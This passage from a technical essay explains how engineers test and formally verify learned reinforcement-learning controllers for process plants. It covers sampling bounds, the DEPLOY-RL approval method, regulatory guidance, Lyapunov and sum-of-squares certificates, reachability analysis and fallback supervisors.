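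Control engineers have long used random sampling to analyse robustness. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) uses it before training, to check whether a control problem needs reinforcement learning. The researchers simulate a standard MPC controller from random starting states with random disturbances, and compare it with one that knows every disturbance in advance. If this knowledge hardly helps, they conclude that the standard controller is good enough. The engineer can then skip both the training and the 299 tests.

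The 95 percent confidence applies to a single policy that the engineer chose before testing. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each fail exactly 1 percent of the time, runs 299 tests on each and installs one that passes them all. The chance that at least one policy passes all its tests is 64 percent. To allow at most one failure and keep the same bound, the engineer must plan 473 tests from the start.

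For many plants, a bound of 1 percent is not strict enough. Suppose the policy fails under a rare combination of warm sea, high flow and dirty surfaces that makes up 0.1 percent of the distribution. The probability that all 299 tests miss it is $0.999^{299} = 0.74$. If the exchanger meets one new condition from this distribution every day, it will encounter the failing combination about seven times in twenty years. To bound the failure rate below 0.1 percent, the engineer needs 2,995 passes.

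The bound holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled. If some conditions are up to five times as common in service as in the sample, the failure rate in service could be nearly 5 percent. If conditions occur in service that the sample could never have contained, there is no bound. If the tests ran in a simulator, the bound applies only to failures in the simulator.

### How DEPLOY-RL searches for failures

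Random testing is also wasteful when a policy fails only near one edge of its range, because nearly all the tests fall far from that edge. A directed search uses earlier results to choose the next test. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator. But if it finds none, the engineer cannot calculate a failure rate from the number of passes, because the tests were not a random sample.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) therefore combine a directed search with a separate statistical rule for approving policies in *DEPLOY-RL*. They tested this approach on simulations of a paper machine and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark based on a chemical plant. For the paper machine, each test condition combines noise, delay and drift, and each run simulates eight hours of production. The score starts at 1 and drops for time outside the quality limits, for the severity of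 the worst results and for slow recovery. A score below 0.8 is a failure.

The search starts with 50 runs. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that fits a smooth surface through the scores, then gives a predicted score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every untested condition. The program next simulates the condition with the highest value of

$$-\,|\mu - 0.8| + 2\sigma + \gamma\,w.$$

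The term $-|\mu - 0.8|$ favours conditions near the border between passing and failing, and $2\sigma$ favours conditions where the model's prediction is uncertain. The weight $w$ is how often the condition is expected to occur in service, relative to an even spread over the range, capped at 5. Its multiplier $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. After each run, the program updates the surface and chooses the next condition.

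Suppose scores range from 0 to 1. A doubtful condition has a predicted score of 0.82 with an uncertainty of 0.10, and a safe-looking one has a predicted score of 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.02. If $w$ is 1 for both, their initial values are 0.68 and 0.39, so the program tests the doubtful one. After 100 more runs, $\gamma$ is about 1.8. If the safe-looking condition has a $w$ of 2, its value is 3.49 and the doubtful one's is 1.98, so the program tests the safe-looking one.

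Late in the search, the program can therefore favor common conditions over those with more uncertain results. This makes sense if the aim is to decide whether the overall failure rate is acceptable, but the program may never thoroughly test a failing region that holds 0.1 percent of the distribution. The smooth surface also fits poorly where the score drops suddenly, as it can where a control loop stops recovering and starts to diverge.

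After the search, the program summarizes the results in a few numbers. A small neural network, trained on 200 other policies, converts these numbers into a predicted risk between 0 and 1. To correct for the network's underestimates, Jang and colleagues simulated another 500 policies under new conditions drawn at random from those expected in service. They labelled a policy unsafe if it failed under more than 5 percent of these conditions. The error is 1 minus the predicted risk for an unsafe policy and zero for a safe one. The correction $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.

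The program approves a new policy if the predicted risk plus $q$ is at most 0.05, and rejects it if the predicted risk alone is above 0.05. In all other cases the program abstains, and a PID or MPC controller runs the plant.

Averaged over the two processes, 4.4 percent of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. The search took 152 runs per policy, 18 percent fewer than the 185 taken by Straddle, an older search method that works the same way but lacks the frequency term. Two other methods took 280 and 320. The program reached a definite decision, either approval or rejection, on 88.6 percent of policies.

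Linear controllers were also far from safe under these stresses. By the same measure, PID had a failure rate of 22.3 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for plain learned policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The 152 runs do not include those needed for calibration. Jang and colleagues consider the labels accurate enough with 500 runs or more per policy. Labelling 500 policies with 500 runs each takes 250,000 runs, 20 times as many as the grid of 12,500. This can be worthwhile for a company that judges hundreds of similar policies. For a single policy, random testing takes fewer runs, since 59 runs without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. But many good policies also fail this test. A policy that fails only 1 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of passing all 59 runs.

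### What DEPLOY-RL guarantees

The figure of 4.4 percent is a measurement from simulations. What Jang and colleagues prove is a bound on something else:

$$P(\text{approved and unsafe}) \le 0.10.$$

A plant owner would rather know what share of the approved policies is unsafe, and this bound does not limit that share to 10 percent. If the program judges 1,000 policies, on average up to 100 may be both approved and unsafe. That is up to 12.5 percent of the approved policies if it approves 800, and up to two thirds if it approves only 150.

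Even a useless risk predictor can satisfy the bound. Suppose 45 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, and the network predicts a risk of zero for every policy. The 455 safe policies have zero error, so the 451st smallest error is zero and $q = 0$. The program then approves every policy, and the guarantee still holds even though about 9 percent of them are unsafe.

If the calibration set contains 50 or more unsafe policies, a useless predictor no longer passes. The program then approves policies only if the network assigned a risk of at least 0.95 to all but 49 of the unsafe ones. The guarantee's protection therefore depends on how many unsafe policies the training procedure produces.

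A policy that counts as safe can also fail fairly often under stressed conditions. The expected service in these experiments was 70 percent normal conditions and 30 percent stressed ones. A policy that never fails under normal conditions but fails under one in six stressed conditions therefore fails 5 percent of the time overall, which is within the limit.

The proof requires the new policy to come from the same source as the calibration policies. An engineer who trains ten policies and submits the best-looking one violates this requirement. Service conditions also have to match the expected ones. In the simulations, the share of unsafe policies among those approved rose to 7.2 percent when conditions differed by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4 percent to 9.2 percent. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator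 against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before relying on an approval.

### Official guidance on the tested range

Official guidance has hardly addressed how much of the operating range an owner should test. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American utilities and other critical industries are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks, and that few safeguards exist so far. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed them to attacks that utilities still struggle with.

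CISA's guidance, written with other American agencies and agencies from six other countries, covers *operational technology*, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies advise owners to learn in which states an AI system can fail, set safe operating limits, and decide in advance when to return to conventional control. This comes close to linking the evidence to an operating range, but the agencies do not ask owners to show that their tests covered the range, and they do not specify a number of tests. The guidance is also voluntary. The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but this is hard to apply to a policy that moves a valve every second, because nobody can approve each move.

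NIST, the United States standards institute, is planning further guidance, which it outlines in a two-page concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). One example in the note is a plant-monitoring system that operators watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". The owner of a learned controller needs a verified region, but the note contains no test requirements. In September 2026 NIST also published a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The changes it announced cover subjects such as asset management and network monitoring, but not the testing of AI controllers.

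The closest match is *Annex 22*, a set of draft rules for AI in the manufacture of medicines from PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, a manufacturer must describe the full range of inputs the model will meet, including rare variations, before acceptance testing. The test data must cover that range, with enough data in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. After any change to the model, the system or the process, the manufacturer must consider retesting and justify any decision not to. During operation, the manufacturer must monitor whether inputs stay within the described range.

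These rules would suit the exchanger well. If the engineer divided its range into nine regions by flow and sea temperature, and wanted 95 percent confidence for each region that the failure rate there was below 1 percent, the policy would have to pass 299 tests per region, or $9 \times 299 = 2{,}691$ in total.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called the annex a draft in November 2026. The annex applies only to medicines, and PIC/S wrote it mainly for models that predict or classify, such as one that accepts or rejects tablets. A frozen policy would meet its condition that the same input must always give the same output, but a policy that keeps learning during use would not be allowed in critical applications.

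Running the tests in simulation raises a further problem, because PIC/S advises against generated test data and requires a full justification from anyone who uses them. A manufacturer can collect real images to test a model that inspects tablets, but old recordings cannot be used in the same way to test a controller, because the policy's own actions determine the measurements that follow. A manufacturer with a learned controller would therefore have to justify the simulator or run the 2,691 tests on the plant, which would take more than seven months at two hours each.

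## Assumptions and proofs that reach beyond the tested points

An engineer must assume something about a control loop to predict its behavior in states that no step test visited. With a PID controller, the assumption is that the loop is linear. Weaker assumptions also allow some extrapolation, and the engineer can sometimes prove them from the policy network's weights and a model of the plant.

### Contraction

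A loop is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories that receive the same inputs approach each other exponentially:

$$|x_1(t) - x_2(t)| \le m\,e^{-\lambda t}\,|x_1(0) - x_2(0)|.$$

The constants $m$ and $\lambda$ must be the same for every pair of starting states and every input. Control theorists also call this property incremental exponential stability. Stable linear loops have it, and so do some nonlinear ones.

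Take the earlier plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u + d$ and the policy with two ReLUs, but reduce the ReLU weight from 0.7 to 0.4. The loop becomes

$$x^+ = 0.4\,x + d \quad (-1 \le x \le 1), \qquad x^+ = 0.8\,x - 0.4 + d \quad (x > 1),$$

with a mirror image below −1. Its slope is never more than 0.8, so two trajectories under the same load get at least 20 percent closer with every sample. Suppose an engineer records the response to some load pattern from rest. If the same loads arrive when the deviation is 8, the new trace differs from the recorded one by at most 0.86 after 10 samples and 0.09 after 20. One record therefore predicts the response to that load pattern from every starting state, apart from a transient that fades at a known rate.

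Contraction does not predict the exact response to loads of other sizes. Here a load of 0.3 gives a steady deviation of 0.5, and a load of 0.6 gives 1. Superposition then predicts 2 for a load of 1.2, but the loop settles at 4. Contraction only guarantees that if two loads differ by at most $\delta$, their steady deviations differ by at most $\delta/(1-0.8) = 5\delta$. An engineer needs a constant like this 5 to bound the deviation at loads between the tested ones. No such constant existed for the original policy, whose loop diverged at a load of 0.7.

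With several state variables, the engineer has to find a single measure of distance between trajectories that shrinks at every state. Checking the eigenvalues at each state separately is not enough. The earlier loop with the hidden oscillation would have been stable with either local gain held constant, yet with no load it could either rest or oscillate. The resting and oscillating trajectories have the same input but never converge, so the loop cannot be contracting.

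For many plants, contraction can hold only in a limited region. If the plant is unstable and the actuator has limits, large deviations grow whatever the controller does. The engineer then also has to prove that trajectories stay inside the region.

### Networks with built-in limits

A designer can build some of these properties into the network. A *Lipschitz-bounded* network has a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. The simplest limit is the product of each layer's largest gain, since ReLU and tanh units never have a slope above 1. The training program scales the weights down whenever this product gets too large.

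Such limits are usually stricter than necessary. In the original policy, the direct term has a weight of 0.8 and the two ReLUs contribute up to 0.7 each, so a crude bound on the gain is 2.2, although the true gain never exceeds 0.8. To bring the crude bound down to 0.8, the designer would have to multiply every weight by 0.36. The gain would then be 0.29 near the setpoint and 0.036 farther out, and the region of attraction would shrink from 7 to 1.6. The stricter limit makes this loop worse because an unstable plant also needs a minimum gain, which a Lipschitz bound does not guarantee.

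If the plant is stable on its own, the bound can guarantee contraction. For the plant $x^+ = 0.9x + u + d$, any policy whose slope stays below 0.1 in magnitude gives a contracting loop. But this limit on the slope makes control weak. Under a steady load of 1, the deviation is 10 without a controller, more than 5 with a policy that meets the bound and outputs zero at the setpoint, and 1 with a linear controller with a gain of 0.9.

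Designers can limit a recurrent policy's memory in a similar way. The earlier hidden unit $h^+ = \tanh(2h + x)$ acted as a switch because it amplified its own value. If its weight on $h$ has magnitude below 1, two copies with different memories converge once they receive the same measurements. Some versions of *recurrent equilibrium networks*, a broad class that includes layered and recurrent networks, remain contracting whatever weights training gives them. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) shows how to analyse loops that contain networks of this class.

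The influence of past inputs on a contracting policy fades over time, which is a drawback in process control. The running total in a PID controller has a weight of exactly 1 on its own previous value, so the influence of past errors doesn't fade. A strictly contracting policy can't contain such a term, so a steady load will usually leave a steady error. The designer can add an integral term outside the network. With or without that term, the whole loop has to be analysed, because a contracting policy does not guarantee a contracting loop. For example, a policy that always outputs zero is contracting, but the plant $x^+ = 1.2x$ diverges under it.

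### Policies built around a linear controller

Some designs let the network adjust only the gains of a PI or PID controller. If the integral gain never reaches zero and the loop settles, there is no steady-state error. An engineer can also plot and interpret the gains, which is hard to do with thousands of weights. But stability at each fixed set of gains doesn't guarantee stability while the network is changing them.

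The plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ illustrates the problem under the PI controller $u = -Kx - kI$, where $I$ is the running total of past deviations.

| Setting | $K$ | $k$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.4 | 2.0 | deviations fade by about 11 percent per sample |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.1 | deviations fade by about 5 percent per sample |
| Alternating between the two | | | deviations grow by about 61 percent every two samples |

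A network that sets the gains from $x$ and $I$ could produce this alternation, because the loop needs the strong setting in one direction of the $(x, I)$ plane and the weak setting in another.

The designer can rule it out by confining each gain to a range and finding one quadratic function of $x$ and $I$ that decreases at all four corners of the rectangle of permitted gains. For a linear plant, the function then decreases for every setting inside the rectangle, however quickly the network changes the gains. No such function exists for a rectangle that contains both settings in the table, so the network has less freedom to adapt. The guarantee also depends on the plant model. The learned PID schedule in the earlier reactor simulation went unstable where the plant's own gain changed sign, and an analysis that assumed a fixed plant gain would not have covered that case.

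Another option is the design by Quartz and colleagues described earlier, which makes the policy's gain match a linear controller's near the setpoint. They developed it because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to bring a system close to its operating point and then leave it oscillating there. They prove that such training typically guarantees only *practical stability*, meaning the loop gets close to the operating point but may not settle on it. After training, they also subtract the policy's output at the operating point, so the corrected output there is exactly zero.

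The match does not have to be perfect. The plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ is stable with any gain between 0.2 and 2.2, so a policy meant to have a gain of 0.8 that ends up with 0.6 still has a stable operating point. However, the linearization theorem again guarantees stability only within an unknown radius. The original ReLU policy matches a gain of 0.8 exactly, yet the system still diverges from a deviation of 8. Quartz and colleagues also found that if the program used the linear controller from the start of training, most of the data came from near the operating point, and the policy performed poorly elsewhere. They therefore trained the policy and estimated the linear model at the same time.

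### How a Lyapunov function certifies a region

To certify that the loop recovers from large deviations, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a function $V(x)$ that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step of the loop. If $V$ decreases from every state with $V(x) \le \gamma$ except the operating point, no trajectory can leave this set of states, because $V$ would have to rise above $\gamma$. Trajectories keep moving to lower values of $V$ and converge to the operating point, so the whole set belongs to the region of attraction. The engineer has to check only one step from each state rather than follow whole trajectories.

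For the original ReLU policy, $V = x^2$ is enough. Between −1 and 1, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.4, so $V$ falls to 16 percent of its value. Above 1, the decrease in one step is

$$x^2 - (1.1x - 0.7)^2 = 0.07\,(7 - x)(3x - 1),$$

which is positive up to $x = 7$. The loop below −1 is a mirror image. The proof therefore covers every starting deviation smaller than 7, which is the exact region of attraction.

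The same reasoning can include loads. If the load always stays between −0.3 and 0.3, a deviation of at most 4 remains at most 4, since $1.1 \times 4 - 0.7 + 0.3 = 4$. This holds for steps, ramps, noise and any other load pattern within those limits, while a step test with a load of 0.3 tests only one. Larger loads shrink the region, so with loads of up to 0.6, a deviation that starts within 1 stays within 1.

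A suitable $V$ is easy to guess for a system with one state variable, but with four or six variables, finding $V$ and checking it both require a computer.

### Sum-of-squares programs

One method uses polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 3 = (x-1)^2 + 2$ is at least 2 everywhere. If an inequality has to hold only in some region, the program may also use the inequalities that define the region, multiplied by terms that are never negative. For the loop above 1, such a certificate is

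$$0.07\,(7-x)(3x-1) = 0.21\,(x-1)(7-x) + 0.14\,(7-x).$$

Between 1 and 7, neither $x-1$ nor $7-x$ is negative, so the left side can't be negative. Anyone can check this line by multiplying it out. Finding the numbers 0.21 and 0.14 is the hard part. In larger problems, people search for such numbers and for the coefficients of $V$ by solving a *semidefinite program*, a standard type of optimization over matrices.

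A ReLU fits this method exactly. The output $y$ of a unit with input $w$ is the only number that satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge w, \qquad y\,(y - w) = 0.$$

Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so a program can only enclose it between simpler curves, which makes the result more pessimistic. Detailleur and colleagues suggest using the similar curve $cx/\sqrt{1 + c^2x^2}$ instead, which polynomials can describe exactly. The plant model must also be polynomial. They report that the method can handle networks of up to several hundred units, although deciding stability is NP-hard in general even with a single unit.

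They tested it on an unstable plant with two state variables and an actuator limited to ±1. One variable grows by 5 percent per sample and the actuator can change it by at most 0.1, so no controller can bring it back from beyond 2. The policy was a small ReLU network that imitated a model predictive controller. The program started from a small ellipse supplied by the linearization and enlarged the certified region over seven rounds. The final region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller could find a plan, but it included some states outside that set.

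*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025), by the same researchers, applied a similar method to a real machine, a two-wheeled balancing robot 14 cm tall. The four state variables are the robot's position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt. Its motors accept at most 2 volts, so no controller can recover from every tilt. The network imitated a predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's small computer. The program certified a region around the upright position.

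On the robot, the network's typical position error was 1.7 cm, compared with 2.8 cm for a linear controller. The linear controller did better on tilt, with an error of 0.017 radians against 0.024. The proof covers a linear model of the robot, which leaves out some play in the real gears. The experiments support the assumption that this difference is harmless, but the proof does not establish it.

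### A certificate for an unstable system

A program can also return a certificate that proves nothing. Detailleur and colleagues demonstrate this with the loop $x^+ = 2x$, which doubles every deviation and is obviously unstable. They consider only deviations up to 0.5 and the function

$$V(x) = \tfrac15\,(x-2)^2(x+2)^2.$$

$V$ is never negative, and it decreases at every step that starts from a nonzero deviation within 0.5. From 0.25, the state moves to 0.5 and then to 1, while $V$ falls from 3.10 to 2.81 and then to 1.80. $V$ therefore satisfies the search's conditions for a limited region.

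The error is that $V$ has a peak at the operating point instead of a minimum, so $V$ decreases as the state moves away. Earlier studies avoided this by allowing only functions that are certain to have their minimum there, usually simple quadratic ones. But this restriction can exclude the functions that would certify a larger region.

Detailleur and colleagues offer two fixes. One keeps the restriction but uses a much richer family, in which every term has its minimum at the operating point. The other allows any nonnegative $V$ but also requires a proof that trajectories can't leave the region. The loop $x^+ = 2x$ fails this requirement because a deviation of 0.4 grows to 0.8 in one step.

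This extra proof is enough because the method requires $V$ to fall by at least $x^2$ at each step, and $V$ can't fall below zero. If the trajectory stays in the region forever, the squares of all future deviations add up to no more than the starting value of $V$, so the deviations must shrink to zero. An earlier version of the work, *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), proves that $V$ must then have its minimum at the operating point.

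### Checking a region box by box

*Bound propagation*, which works without polynomials, divides the region into boxes, calculates bounds on everything the loop can do from each box, and splits any box whose bounds are too loose.

On the box from $x = 2$ to $x = 3$, the ReLU policy's output lies between −1.0 and −0.9, so the next deviation is at most $1.2 \times 3 - 0.9 = 2.7$. This does not prove a decrease, because the deviation may have started at 2. On the smaller box from 2 to 2.25, the upper bound is $1.2 \times 2.25 - 0.9 = 1.8$, which is below 2 and therefore proves a decrease. Near $x = 7$ the decrease is small, so the boxes have to be much narrower. They would have to become arbitrarily narrow towards $x = 0$, so verifiers treat a small area around the operating point separately. In practice, verifiers use sloping bounds instead of constant ones, which reduces the number of splits,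 but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy together with a neural network for $V$ and checked the pair with the verifier α,β-CROWN. They trained five times on each system, and all five runs passed the check shown here.

| Simulated system | State variables | Strongest check that all runs passed | Example time for a formal proof |
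|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and others | 2 | formal proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | formal proof | 21 hours |
| Three planar aircraft | 6 | a targeted search found no violation | 58 hours for one aircraft, partial proof |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | random trajectories converged | none |

On the two-variable systems, an older solver took between two minutes and eleven hours. For the cart, the average certified region was about 330 times as large as the best earlier result, and the method behind that result had succeeded in only one run out of five. The partial proof for the six-variable aircraft shows that trajectories can't leave a certain set, but not that they converge. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million trajectories converged, but the targeted search still often found states where $V$ did not decrease.

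Even the formal proofs leave out a small set around the operating point. They show that trajectories enter this set and stay there, but not that they settle at the operating point. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) closes this gap by using the linearization inside a small ball around that point and a solver outside it.

Li and colleagues also stopped the training after its first stage and checked the resulting policies. For both the cart and one of the six-variable aircraft, the policies from every run passed the test with random trajectories, but none passed the targeted search or the formal check. A policy can therefore pass a test on sampled trajectories and still fail a formal check. Those policies might still have worked in use, because $V$ can rise briefly along a trajectory that converges.

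When a full proof isn't feasible, an engineer can combine a partial proof with tests. Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, verify an inner region box by box, then add an outer region learned by a network and tested only on samples. Together, the two regions covered on average 72 and 83 percent of the region of attraction found by simulation for a vehicle on two paths, and 19 percent for a planar quadrotor. Their controller was a conventional nonlinear one, so these percentages measure how well the method estimates a region of attraction, not how learned policies behave.

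### Worst-case reachability

A Lyapunov proof shows that the loop returns to equilibrium. For some plants, it matters more that the loop never enters a dangerous state, such as a reactor temperature above its limit. *Reachability analysis* works backwards from the dangerous states to find every starting state from which the worst possible disturbances could drive the loop into them within a given time.

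*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) also accounts for measurement errors. If the controller is a neural network, the method finds limits on its output for all the readings that could occur at a given true state, then assumes the output could be anything within those limits. The method may reject some safe states, but it does not accept an unsafe one if the assumed limits are correct.

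Suppose the measurement in the scalar loop can be wrong by up to 0.1. Beyond a deviation of 1.1, the policy's gain is 0.1, so its output is wrong by at most 0.01. In the worst case, this acts like an extra load of 0.01 and moves the limit of recovery from 7 to 6.9. In a region where the policy had a gain of 5, the same measurement error could change its output by 0.5.

The guarantee covers only the chosen time period. A proof for the next ten minutes does not rule out a slow drift towards the dangerous state over an hour.

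### What every proof assumes about the plant

All these proofs need a model of the plant whose error stays within known limits. In the scalar loop, if the plant's true coefficient is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the loop above 1 becomes $x^+ = 1.15x - 0.7$ and recovers only from deviations below 4.67. This 4 percent error in the plant model removes a third of the certified region. An engineer who knows only that the coefficient lies between 1.15 and 1.25 can therefore certify recovery only from deviations below 4.67.

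Hu and colleagues estimate the model from recorded data. They assume that the plant's rate of change is a weighted sum of known functions, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, with unknown weights. The list must include every function that appears in the plant's true dynamics, but it may include others. With exact and sufficiently varied data, they need only as many samples as there are functions in the list. When the data contain errors, the proof must hold for every set of weights consistent with the data.

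Step tests can show that the plant model is wrong. With a coefficient of 1.2, a load of 0.3 gives a steady deviation of 0.5. With a coefficient of 1.25, the deviation is 0.545, which is 9 percent larger, and an engineer could probably see the difference in a trace. A few live tests can therefore check the model, and the proof extends the result to states that nobody tested. But the tests check the model only near the tested states. If a valve sticks or a reaction behaves differently farther out, the engineer has to learn that from another source.

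For process plants, this assumption is often easier to defend than an assumption about the network. Engineers have flow balances, valve curves and reaction data for the plant, and the verifier uses the network's exact weights. The assumed error still has to cover fouling, changing delays and unmeasured feed composition, and wide error limits can make the certified region too small to be useful.

### Staying inside the region with a fallback controller

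An engineer can also use a supervisor, a simple program that lets the neural policy act only inside a chosen region and otherwise switches to a fallback controller. The region can be one that a proof has certified or the range of conditions that the tests covered. With a tested region, the supervisor limits the damage if the policy fails between the test points, but it does not prove that the policy works there.

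The engineer then has to show that the fallback can recover from every state in which it might take over. Suppose the plant is $x^+ = 1.2x + u + d$, the actuator is limited to ±1, the load $d$ stays within ±0.3, and the fallback is the linear controller $u = -0.8x$. At large deviations the actuator reaches its limit, which is still enough to shrink any deviation smaller than 3.5.

But a supervisor that switches when the measurement passes 3.5 acts too late. If the engineer knows nothing about the policy, the supervisor has to allow for a full push in the wrong direction just before the switch. From a deviation of $s$, the next deviation could be as large as $1.2s + 1.3$. To keep this below 3.5, the supervisor has to switch at 1.83. If switching takes one sample longer, the threshold drops to 0.44, which leaves the network only a small range to operate in.

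A supervisor that predicts the next state can leave the network in control over most of the range. Before it applies the network's action, it calculates the largest deviation possible at the next step and uses the fallback if that could reach 3.5. The supervisor in the earlier reactor simulation worked this way. Prediction requires a plant model, a bound on the load and a correct measurement. Lin and colleagues point out that the standard theory guarantees safety if the safe controller takes over at the boundary of the unsafe set, but only when the controller knows the true state. If the measurement is uncertain, the supervisor has to switch earlier.

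The handover also depends on the error the fallback controller has accumulated. Suppose a PID controller keeps running in the background while the exchanger's network holds the outlet 0.1 °C too warm for ten hours. The PID controller's running total of the error reaches 60 degree-minutes. With an integral gain of 1 percent per degree-minute, it would open the valve an extra 60 percent when it took over. Engineers prevent this by resetting the running total at the moment of the switch, so that the PID controller's first output equals the network's last.

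Switching back needs its own check, since two controllers that are each stable can produce a growing oscillation when they alternate, as the two PI settings did. The supervisor can keep the fallback active for a minimum time or until the deviation is small. Another option is to prove that switching is stable by finding a single Lyapunov function that decreases under both controllers.

The supervisor can keep the outlet temperature away from a limit, but it can't control loads such as the seawater temperature. When a load leaves the tested range, the fallback has to run the plant in those conditions, so the engineer needs separate evidence that it can. If the fallback is a PID controller on a nearly linear plant, a few step tests, a gain margin, and some live tests may be enough. In the live tests, the engineer forces the handover and records what the valve does.
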